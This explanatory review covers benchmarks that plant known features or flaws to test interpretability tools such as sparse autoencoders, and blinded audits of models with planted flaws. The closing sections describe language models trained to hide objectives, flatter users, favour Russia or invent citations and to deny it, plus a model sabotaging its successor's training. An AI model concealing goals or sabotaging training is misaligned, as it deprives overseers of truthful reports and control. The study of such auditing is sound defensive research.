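*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* introduced SynD5 in 2023, an early benchmark for methods that report written descriptions. Each of its 300 problems contains two collections of generated texts and a goal, such as finding how the collections differ in topic. One collection might be mostly about sports and the other mostly about art, with 60% to 100% of the texts in each on its chosen topic. All the texts in the first collection are in English, and all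 those in the second are in French. The difference in language is more obvious, but only the difference in topic counts as correct because it matches the goal.

The tested method had GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model propose differences between the two collections. In some versions, a second model then checked how often each proposal was true in each collection, and the method reported the proposal with the largest gap between the two rates. Claude-v1.3 judged whether the reported difference meant the same as the planted one.

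| Version | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and check | 27% | 12% |
| Check only | 15% | 2% |
| Goal only | 8% | 4% |
| Neither | 5% | 1% |

Each problem has one planted answer and the method gives one report, so precision, recall and F1 all equal these percentages. The results are too old to show what current models can do, but the design is still useful because it separates validity from relevance. SynD5 counts "is in English" as an error even though it is a valid difference, so many of the best version's reports on the 73% of problems it got wrong may be true. When looking for shortcuts, the equivalent goal would be to find properties that predict the label but are unrelated to the intended task.

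### Rare combinations

In SynD5, most texts in a collection have the planted property. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested much rarer features in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked for unexpected pairs of properties in a collection, such as being written in Croatian and containing many emojis. The method needs no labels or classifier, although the same kind of search could look for properties that are associated with a label.

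They ran each text through the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.3 and recorded which latents of an existing sparse autoencoder were active. About 61,500 of these latents already had descriptions. They computed NPMI for each pair of latents, using the second latent in place of the predicted label. They kept pairs with high NPMI and dissimilar descriptions, so that an obvious association such as "dog" and "pet" would not count as a discovery.

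A first test added ten generated texts to 990 texts from the Pile, a large collection used to train language models. The generated texts combined one of three pairs of features: Croatian and emojis, baseball rules and slang, or conservative economic opinions and an academic tone. The sparse autoencoder recovered the planted pairs. A language model that read the texts and listed correlations found the pairs or missed them depending on how the texts were shuffled.

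The next test used 10,000 texts, of which 0.1% to 1% were planted. The sparse autoencoder again recovered the planted pairs. The language model could not read all the texts at once, so it received ten batches of 1,000 and reported up to ten correlations for each. The table shows the number of batches in which it found each planted pair.

| Planted pair | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
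| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economic opinions and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economic opinions and conservatism | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total out of 40 | 1 | 10 | 19 |

Rarity clearly mattered for the language model, but some of the effect comes from splitting the collection into batches. At 0.2% there are 20 planted texts, an average of two per batch. If they are assigned to batches at random, about 12% of batches contain none and another 27% contain only one, which is too few to show a correlation.

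The result also depends on how one combines the batches. At 0.5%, the language model found every pair in at least one batch, so its recall over the whole collection was 1.00, compared with 0.25 at 0.2%. But to find these pairs, a developer would have to read up to 100 reported correlations, most of which would not concern the planted texts.

Jiang and colleagues examined false reports from the sparse autoencoder, at least indirectly. The share of flagged pairs that were relevant rose with the number of planted texts, so a developer searching for a rarer pattern would have to read more unrelated pairs for each relevant one. Some of the unrelated pairs may be real patterns in the Pile. Its question-and-answer texts, for example, often concern software because many come from a programming forum.

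The matching rule was generous because it compared descriptions with keywords. A latent for Russian could count as a match for Croatian, and a pair like "business" and "formal" could count as a match for conservative economics in an academic tone. That pair could also occur without the planted texts, since business texts are often formal. Running the same search on the collection before adding the planted texts would show how many pairs match the keywords by coincidence.

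Rare features can have a much higher NPMI here than in DISCO. If two latents are active in the same 1% of texts and nowhere else, their NPMI is 1. In DISCO, a phrase that appears in 1% of texts and always leads to a positive prediction has an NPMI of only 0.15 if half of all predictions are positive, because so many positive texts lack the phrase. The advantage for rare pairs shrinks if one of the properties also occurs elsewhere. If emojis appear in 1% of the ordinary texts, for example, the NPMI of Croatian and emojis is 0.85 when planted texts make up 1% of the collection, but 0.65 when they make up 0.1%. The cut-off in the larger test was 0.8, so the pair would fail at the lower rate unless the autoencoder had a more specific latent.

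When the planted property was common, the sparse autoencoder had no clear advantage. In another test, Jiang and colleagues compared film descriptions from one genre with other film descriptions, and chatbot answers rewritten in a new tone with the originals. A judge scored how well each method named the genre or tone, from 0 to 1. The autoencoder's top five latents scored 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. GPT-5, asked directly for the main difference, scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones.

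The same paper also reports a naturally occurring pattern in the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model. The autoencoder linked mathematical prompts containing lists to the word "hope" in the answers, which contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language model that had searched the same data missed the pattern. A correlation in training data does not necessarily affect the model, so Jiang and colleagues tested Tulu-3 on new prompts. They found that it had learned to add the phrase, even when answering some coding questions.

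### Many common features

A feature can also be hard to find because there are many others. Arnaudo and colleagues wrote their 200 cover letters for a security job at Google, and set the level of education, programming skills, current employer and other features in each one. The settings were almost independent, and none of the 16 target features was rare. Each letter had two of four optional extras, such as open-source work or a security certificate, so even the extras each appeared in about half of the letters on average.

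Their method has a language model compare two letters at a time. The model names the ways in which they differ and says which letter has more of each property. After 4,000 comparisons, a second model groups the different names for the same property. A statistical model then estimates a score for every letter on every property. If Δ is the difference between two letters' scores:

probability that the model mentions the property = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

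probability that it then favours the first letter = σ(Δ + β)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The value γ reflects how readily the language model mentions the property, and β reflects any preference for the letter it reads first. With γ = −3, the chance of a mention rises from 9% when the letters have equal scores to 27% when Δ is 2. The statistical model therefore also uses cases where the property isn't mentioned as evidence that the two scores are close, because very different scores should lead to a mention fairly often. Finally, a filter removes properties whose scores are too uncertain.

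The simplest alternative was to give all 200 letters to GPT-5.4 and ask for the features that distinguish them. A smaller model then scored the letters on each reported feature. In the table, a method recovers a planted feature if the scores for at least one reported feature have a correlation with it above 0.4 or below −0.4. The next column, which is closer to precision, counts the reported features that mainly follow a single planted feature.

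| Method | Planted features recovered | Reports that follow one planted feature | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons with statistical scores | 16 of 16 | 16 of 21 | $3.45 |
| Same reported features, scored by a language model | 15 of 16 | 14 of 21 | $3.60 |
| GPT-5.4 reads all letters | 13 of 16 | 13 of 21 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 reads all letters, average of 20 scorings | 13 of 16 | 14 of 21 | $3.42 |
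| GPT-5.4 reads 27 samples of 40 letters | 12 of 16 | 11 of 23 | $2.35 |

More scoring did not help GPT-5.4 find the three missing features, so it had overlooked them before scoring. Reading smaller samples did not help either. A language model scoring the same reported features still recovered 15 of the 16, so most of the gain in recall came from comparing letters in pairs. The statistical scores mainly made the reported features easier to tell apart.

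The five remaining reports from the pairwise method may still be true. For example, the letters also differed in their number of spelling mistakes, but this was not among the 16 targets, so an accurate report about spelling would count against the method. Several of the 16 successful reports may also follow the same feature.

Some of the recall may come from guessing. Every method received the job advertisement, and ten of the 16 planted features correspond to something in it, such as Python or a master's degree. A model could list those without reading any letters, and the scoring step would then count many of them as recovered. Arnaudo and colleagues included a version that received no data in their study of online debates, where nobody knew the true features. Running the same baseline on the cover letters would show how many of GPT-5.4's 13 features came from reading the letters. It would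 also make the pairwise method's advantage easier to judge, because the six features without a counterpart in the advertisement most resemble an unexpected shortcut.

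## Tests on features inside the model

HypotheSAEs and the method of Jiang and colleagues both describe the latents of a sparse autoencoder, so they can report a feature only if the autoencoder has separated it from the others. Researchers can test this separation by itself by simulating a model's internal activity from features they have chosen, training an autoencoder on it, and comparing the latents with the known features.

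### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The simulations assume that every feature has a fixed direction in this activity, which is itself a list of numbers of the same length. The activity a is the sum of the directions d of the features present, each multiplied by its strength c, plus a constant b:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

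Only a few features are present at once, so most strengths are zero. This lets a model represent many more features than its activity has dimensions (numbers in the list). The features' directions then have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

A sparse autoencoder receives only the activity and has to work out the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe the usual design. It has the same general form as in HypotheSAEs, but starts from the activity a instead of a text's embedding: an encoder computes the latents, and a decoder rebuilds the activity from them as â. The decoder has one direction for each latent. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

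‖a − â‖² + λ × (penalty for active latents)

Some designs set a fixed limit on the number of active latents instead of using a penalty. TopK, the rule in HypotheSAEs, limits each input separately, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so one input can have more active latents than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder must also rebuild the activity from its first 128 latents alone, then from the first 512, and so on, which encourages it to put general features first. The average number of active latents per input is called L0.

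When feature directions overlap, it is hard to tell which features are present. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has (0.6, 0.8). A latent that measures activity along A's direction has the value 0.6 when only B is present at full strength, and 0.5 when only A is present at half strength. No threshold on that value can detect A in the second case without also falsely detecting it in the first. An encoder can use weights that cancel B's contribution, but with thousands of features in a few hundred dimensions, it can't cancel the contributions of all the others.

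### Two meanings of recall

Researchers can score a latent as a yes-or-no detector that fires when its value is above zero. Precision and recall then count inputs instead of reported features. Of the inputs that contain the feature, the share on which the latent fires is called firing recall here. Earlier tests in this field mostly measured the share of planted features that a method found. For an autoencoder, that is the share of true features that have a matching latent, or coverage recall.

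Firing recall and coverage recall can differ greatly. If a model has ten features and an autoencoder has perfect detectors for three of them, its average firing recall over those three is 1.00, but its coverage recall is 0.30. If it has a latent for every feature but each latent fires only half the time it should, firing recall is 0.50 and coverage recall is 1.00. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut needs good coverage recall first, then good firing recall to flag every affected text once they have found the shortcut's latent.

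### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released their benchmark in February 2026. It simulates activity with 768 dimensions from 16,384 known features, and produces each example in three steps:

1. Draw the features that fire. The initial probabilities run from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and some features tend to fire together.
2. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of the same parent can fire.
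3. Draw a strength for each remaining feature and add up the directions.

On average, 34 features are active at once. The directions are as close to perpendicular as the researchers could make them, but each still has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million examples. They matched each latent to the true feature whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity with the latent's direction. Then they computed the latent's precision, recall and F1 over many test examples, and averaged each score over all the latents. Two latents could match the same feature, so they also reported how many latents matched a feature that no other latent did.

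The best design, Matryoshka, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes trained on the same activity with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the activity contains information that the autoencoders didn't extract. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they had labels and the researchers tuned a threshold for each one to maximise F1, whereas a latent counts as firing at any value above zero. The probes also covered only the 4,096 most common features, while a latent could match any of the 16,384.

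Allowing more latents to fire raised recall and lowered precision, so a developer can't improve both scores just by changing L0. This trade-off is expected when directions overlap, because a more permissive encoder picks up weak features but also responds to neighbouring ones.

The mean F1 of 0.88 is averaged over latents, so it is a poor measure of how many features the autoencoder covers. With 4,096 latents, at most a quarter of the 16,384 features can have a latent of their own. If F1 were averaged over features instead, with zero for every feature without a latent, the result could not exceed 0.22. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a narrow autoencoder because they expect real language models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. The features left out are probably mostly rare, so a shortcut that affects only 0.3% of texts could be among them.

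### Rare features

The probes' average accuracy of 0.9998 sounds much better than an F1 of 0.974. The table gives the scores of four detectors for a feature present in 4 of every 1,000 inputs.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same precision and recall as the average probe | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.9998 |
| Finds half the cases, with no false alarms | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.9980 |
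| Finds every case, but half its alarms are false | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.9960 |
| Never fires | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.9960 |

The detector that finds every case has the same accuracy as the one that never fires.

Rare features are also harder to learn. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show that under plain gradient descent the correction to a latent's direction is proportional to how often the latent is active. If the most common feature is active 40% of the time and the rarest 0.05%, the rarest would take at least 800 times as long to learn. Many autoencoders are trained with the Adam optimiser, which reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it.

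Their own autoencoder, BeFOND, corrects for frequency and replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation in which latents compete to explain the same activity. They illustrate this competition with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the correct probability of the sprinkler falls from 0.29 to 0.03, although the lawn hasn't changed. The best encoder that uses a single weighted sum for each cause gives 0.14 before and 0.06 after. They prove that such an encoder can't be exactly right when two directions overlap without being parallel.

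Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench data with 16,384 latents, one for every feature. They matched latents and features one to one, then averaged F1 over all features and separately over the rarest quarter. BeFOND beat the other designs on all of these measures and made few errors in detecting rare features. These scores depend on both how many features the latents cover and how accurately the latents fire, so they cover more of what the developer wants to know than the mean over latents does. But training BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as training BatchTopK.

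### How one latent absorbs another's feature

Some low firing recall is caused by what Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call feature absorption. They demonstrated it with four known features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made one change, allowing feature 1 to fire only when feature 0 did.

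The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 now represented the sum of both directions, so it could reconstruct the activity by itself. Training favors this solution because the reconstruction is still perfect with one active latent instead of two. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and feature 1 in 5%, so the first latent would miss a fifth of its cases. Its recall would be 0.80 and its precision 1.00.

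Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. They gave it words to spell and looked for latents that detect the first letter. One latent appeared to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Switching that latent off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S". The information about the first letter was still in the model, but in a latent that a developer would describe as "the word short".

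They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing an autoencoder's size or L0 did not solve the problem. The first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and low precision and high recall when it was high, as in SynthSAEBench.

Absorption also makes recall depend on whether the main latent is scored alone or together with the latents that cover its missed cases. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main latent fires in 7 of 10 cases and other latents cover the remaining 3. Firing recall is 0.70 for the main latent and 1.00 for the group. The group's score is a fairer measure of the autoencoder, but the main latent's score is closer to what a developer would experience, because the developer doesn't know which other latents belong to the group. The missed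 cases also follow a pattern. A latent for insults might miss the same insult every time, and a developer who checked a few dozen examples could easily overlook that.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Outside simulations, researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs the activity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reconstruction implies correct features. They simulated 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, so this test measures coverage.

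In the simpler version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variation in the activity but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%. In the second version, some features were much rarer than others, and all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

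An autoencoder can rebuild activity from the wrong directions because many combinations of overlapping directions add up to nearly the same result. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit for every input allows fewer of these combinations. Because TopK succeeded, the results are evidence against particular designs and training settings, but they don't show that sparse autoencoders in general fail at this task.

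SynthSAEBench reports better results, perhaps partly because its features overlap less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso approximate the overlap between nearest neighbours as √(ln N / D) for N features in D dimensions. By that formula, the overlap is about 2.5 times as large in the test with 100 dimensions as in SynthSAEBench. In both tests, reconstruction was a poor guide to quality. In SynthSAEBench, a design called Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, reconstructed the activity best but did badly at finding the features. When the researchers increased the overlap, its reconstruction improved and its F1 fell.

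Korznikov and colleagues also tried a version of this check on real language models, where the true features are unknown. They trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on how well written descriptions predict a latent's activity, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for finding labelled concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

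This is a serious problem for anyone who cites such scores as proof of correct features. However, "close to random" was a fairly loose limit, requiring only a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. Under that limit, a latent that starts perpendicular to a true feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, so these autoencoders could learn a good deal. When BatchTopK directions were fixed completely at random, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal training.

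### Using known features to test the benchmarks

*SAEBench* is the standard collection of tests for autoencoders trained on language models. In May 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checked three SAEBench tests against known features. The study used an "oracle", which had the first 4,096 true directions and always fired correctly, and 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench. A sound test should rank the oracle first and the trained autoencoders by how well they recovered the features.

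Sparse probing trains a small classifier to detect a concept from a few latents. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most important to one concept and checks that related concepts can still be detected. Spurious correlation removal is the test most similar to searching for shortcuts. It trains a classifier on data in which, for example, all the doctors are men, then removes the latents linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's scores and the average cosine similarity of matched latents and features. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1.

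| Test | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing was the most dependable test, but with 16 latents nearly every autoencoder had an accuracy above 0.99, which made them hard to rank. Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable with 10 latents, its standard setting, although it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 latents, better autoencoders tended to get worse scores. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores for both removal tests with 500 latents fell as training went on, which supports the simulation result.

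Planted features are useful here even to someone who doubts that the simulation resembles a real model, because they can expose a test that wrongly ranks a perfect answer below imperfect ones. Nobody could have seen this fault so directly on a real model, where no oracle exists. The study could not check two other SAEBench tests this way because they need real language.

### Why failure in a simulation matters

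SynthSAEBench and the simulation with 3,200 features involve no text, labels or classifier. Because nothing in them makes predictions, a matching latent shows only that the autoencoder has found something the activity encodes. An F1 of 0.88 therefore does not estimate how well an autoencoder would find shortcuts in a toxicity classifier.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that failure under favourable conditions is still informative. Autoencoders are designed for features that are directions adding up to the activity, and the simulation guarantees that its features have this form. If autoencoders make errors there, real models breaking the assumption cannot explain all their errors. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that their independent features should be easier to find than the correlated ones in real models.

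The argument is convincing for the shape of the features but weaker for the rest of the simulation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how much they overlap or how deep their hierarchies are. They estimate that their simulated features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If the real number is much smaller, their test is harder than reality in that respect. The simulation does reproduce several patterns from real models, including Matryoshka's good detection despite poor reconstruction.

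### Labelled concepts in real models

Real models have no list of true features, but researchers can label the inputs for a concept and compute each latent's F1 against the labels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had established that the model uses the two names and their order for this task.

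Many latents had an F1 above 0.8 for some description based on these facts, which is encouraging. However, the researchers chose the best-fitting description for each latent from a set that included combinations such as "Mary or John", and having many descriptions to choose from makes a high F1 easier to get.

They therefore also tested whether swapping latents could change a name or the order inside the model, and compared the results with those from a reference set of directions built from the labels. The best autoencoders did nearly as well as the reference set, and one with random fixed directions did much worse. But the successful ones had been trained on sentences from this task. Basic autoencoders edited less well when trained on ordinary web text than when trained on the task, which matters to a developer who doesn't know what task-specific data to collect.

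Labels cover only the concepts someone thought of. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated firing recall without labels. They gave a language model texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. Of 1,347 easily described latents in Gemma-2-2B, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. When a new text failed to activate a latent, people in a blind comparison judged it indistinguishable from the latent's real examples 79% of the time, so poor imitations don't explain most of the misses.

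Most of the latents tested did well, but the test excluded about 79% of those sampled, largely because they fired too rarely or failed on shortened texts. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got wider. A developer who adds latents to cover more features may therefore get less reliable detectors.

BeFOND's results give some idea of how gains in simulation carry over to a real model. In simulation, with 4,096 latents, its average cosine similarity to the known features was about 0.81, compared with 0.76 for Matryoshka. On 113 labelled classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, its best single latent had an average accuracy of 0.789, compared with 0.774 for Matryoshka. This difference in accuracy is small but probably real, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that a gap of 0.004 on this test exceeded the noise from rerunning it.

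*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, preliminary work from Anthropic in 2024, is the closest of these studies to an actual search for shortcuts. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained some classifiers on latents and others directly on the model's activity to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. On prompts translated into other languages and encodings, the classifier trained on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the other.

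One latent counted strongly towards "harmless" and fired on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers. In the synthetic training prompts, such requests came mostly with harmless questions. When the researchers added similar phrases to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers labelled almost all of the prompts harmless. Phrases chosen by inspecting the raw activity instead of the latents had far less effect.

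The latents revealed a shortcut that nobody had planted, and changing the text confirmed that both classifiers used it. Nobody knows how many other shortcuts the latents missed.

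## Blinded audits of models with planted flaws

Most tests with planted features measure one tool on its own. A developer with a suspect classifier also has to decide what to test, interpret the results and say what is wrong. Researchers can test this whole process with a blinded audit. One party plants a flaw in a model, and another person or an AI system investigates without knowing what the flaw is. The investigator's report counts as a find if it meets a criterion fixed in advance.

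Blinding matters because thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest part of an audit. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to sabotage the training of its successor. An investigator who suspects the sabotage can confirm it fairly easily. A researcher who already knows about it may give it away by accident, for instance by writing instructions that point an AI investigator towards it. The researchers who tested HypotheSAEs had a similar advantage when they adjusted its settings to suit the known topics.

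Fixing the scoring rule in advance guards against generous scoring. Suppose a model underestimates the risk for women over 65, and the investigator reports "something odd about older patients". A researcher who hopes for a good result could count that as a find. They could also exclude a missed flaw as "too weak", or choose a threshold that removes most of the false reports.

### People looking for triggers in an image classifier

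In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with people as the investigators. They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier by altering or relabelling a very small share of its training images. Four triggers were pasted pictures, such as a smiley that made the classifier label any image "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork. The pictures and styles produced the planted label in 82% to 100% of new images, but the objects did so in only 31% to 43%.

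The researchers tested nine tools that generate or assemble images to push the classifier towards a chosen label. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and no single tool raised the average above 50%. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean about 43% had recognised it. None of the tools helped much with the styles. People did best when they saw the images from all nine tools, but the difference was not statistically significant.

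A real audit would be harder, because here the tools were given the label each trigger produced and the right answer was always among the options. The test also had no clean classifier and no "no trigger" option, so it measured success on planted flaws but not false alarms. Casper and colleagues say on their project's website that they kept four more triggers secret, which prevents other researchers from tuning a tool to the known answers.

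### A language model auditing clinical models

Two studies from November 2026 used an AI system as the investigator and included models without a planted flaw. The models in both studies predict a patient's outcome from a table of measurements, so they are not text classifiers.

In the first study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small neural networks on data from simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk of death that rose once a laboratory value passed 6, and others contained none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to write a formula that reproduced each network's predictions. A relationship counted as found if the formula gave it the right sign and at least half its strength in the network.

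With a tool for running calculations, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in the 21 runs on networks without one. It did just as well when it could see only a network's predictions and not its weights. But a false alarm here means only a strong effect at one of the two places where other networks had a planted relationship. Astra's lists of "unexpected" relationships in the clean networks still had three to eight entries per run, mostly small irregularities that the networks really contained.

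Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, so that it underestimated their risk. A reported group counted as a find if it overlapped enough with the true one:

patients in both groups / patients in either group ≥ 0.5

The report also had to give the error's direction correctly and estimate its size as at least half the true value. With the calculation tool, Astra found the group in all six runs. It raised one false alarm in six runs on a network trained on correct records.

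A simple script that tried combinations of patient characteristics found the group in under a second with no false alarms, although it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. A second script, which used a decision tree, missed the group. Liu and Yang designed the scripts' search knowing what form the flaw took, whereas Astra had to design its own search.

Refusals need to be counted separately in such tests. Without the calculation tool and with only a one-sentence general instruction, Astra declined all three audits of the biased network and all three of the clean one, so it had the same number of false alarms on the clean network as a perfect auditor would, zero.

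### Planted flaws in models of real patients

For the second study, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on the records of about 11,700 stroke patients. They then made three flawed copies of each model, one for each kind of flaw:

- **Underestimated group:** the model's log-odds are 1.0 too low for patients with two or three chosen characteristics, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
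- **Reversed risk factor:** a known danger sign, such as drowsiness, lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it.
- **Implausible step:** the predicted risk jumps at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment in the trial.

Astra audited the 24 flawed and 8 clean models three times each, using a tool that returned only predictions. The instructions didn't mention planted flaws, but they asked it to report problems of these three kinds in a form that a program could check.

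Liu and Yang committed the judging rules and the answer key before any run. When they reviewed the set-up, they found that the error message for a failed calculation showed part of the code that added the flaw. They fixed this leak before the first run, and afterwards checked every call to the tool for attempts to look inside it. They also replaced one planted reversal of a risk factor because the original model had hardly used that factor, so reversing it would have changed almost nothing.

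Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so they count as only 24 independent results, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. All three misses were on the model with the weakest planted reversal. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for these kinds of flaw found the flaw in all 24 models.

The false reports were a much bigger problem. Astra reported 1,132 problems, and 60% of the 1,089 that could be checked failed the preset check. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem, and the average was 17 per run, compared with 10 on the flawed models. A developer therefore could not use the presence of reported problems to tell whether a model had a planted flaw.

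Of the 655 reports that failed the check, 412 described a real effect whose average was below the required minimum of 0.25 in log-odds, and another 79 were true for some patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. They classified the failures this way after seeing the results, and said so. Because they had fixed the rule for the check in advance, they still had to report the 60% failure rate.

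The choice of what to count makes an enormous difference to precision and F1, even though recall stays at 0.96:

| What counts as a correct report | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the planted flaw, in flawed models | about 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Any problem that passes the preset check | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Also smaller effects and those that hold for some patients | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The planted flaw was the first problem listed in 68 of the 69 successful runs, so someone who read only the first report from each run on a flawed model would find the flaw 94% of the time. But on clean models, the first report passed the check in only 6 of the 21 runs that listed any problem.

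None of the script's 45 reports failed the check, but this is weak evidence of precision because the script used the same measurements as the check. The script also had a list of established risk factors, while Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of them. Liu and Yang accept that their study doesn't show what a language model would find if nobody told it which kinds of problem to look for. Finding problems without that guidance would be the best reason to use a language model instead of a script.

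As with OpenHypBench, nearly every report gets a verdict under this scoring, whether or not the problem it describes was planted. The scoring would also suit text classifiers if the auditor reported a phrase, the label it makes more likely and the size of its effect. A program could then check the report by inserting the phrase into new texts.

### Hidden objectives in language models

A model that writes text can have more complicated flaws than a reversed risk factor. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers trained a language model to do whatever reward models (which score a language model's answers during training) rate highly, and to conceal this objective. Four blinded teams of people then investigated it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the 95% Wilson interval for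 the success rate is 0.30 to 0.95. This rate comes from a flawed model, so it does not measure the false alarm rate on unmodified models.

Such tests take a lot of work. Marks estimates that building the model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work for one person. A team that has learned the answer also cannot repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models, and also trained the models not to confess.

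The agent questioned a model, sometimes with the help of an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if a language-model judge matched any guess to that behaviour. Over 16 runs per model, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though with one model they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. A tool meant to make the models more honest lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the models' answers then described faults the models didn't have, which misled the agent.

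These success rates measure recall with ten attempts, so nine wrong guesses don't lower the score. An agent that succeeded every time with ten different guesses would have a precision of 0.10 against the planted behaviour and an F1 of 0.18. Sheshadri and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate for unmodified models. Auditing the original Llama in the same way would show how often the agent guesses a common behaviour, such as flattery, without evidence.

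Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, looked for hidden objectives in a model's internal activity. They trained one sparse autoencoder, the atlas, on four language models together. For each new model, they used the atlas to reconstruct as much of the model's activity as possible, then trained a second autoencoder on the remainder. The atlas should capture most of what the new model shares with the other four, leaving the second autoencoder to represent mainly what is unusual about it.

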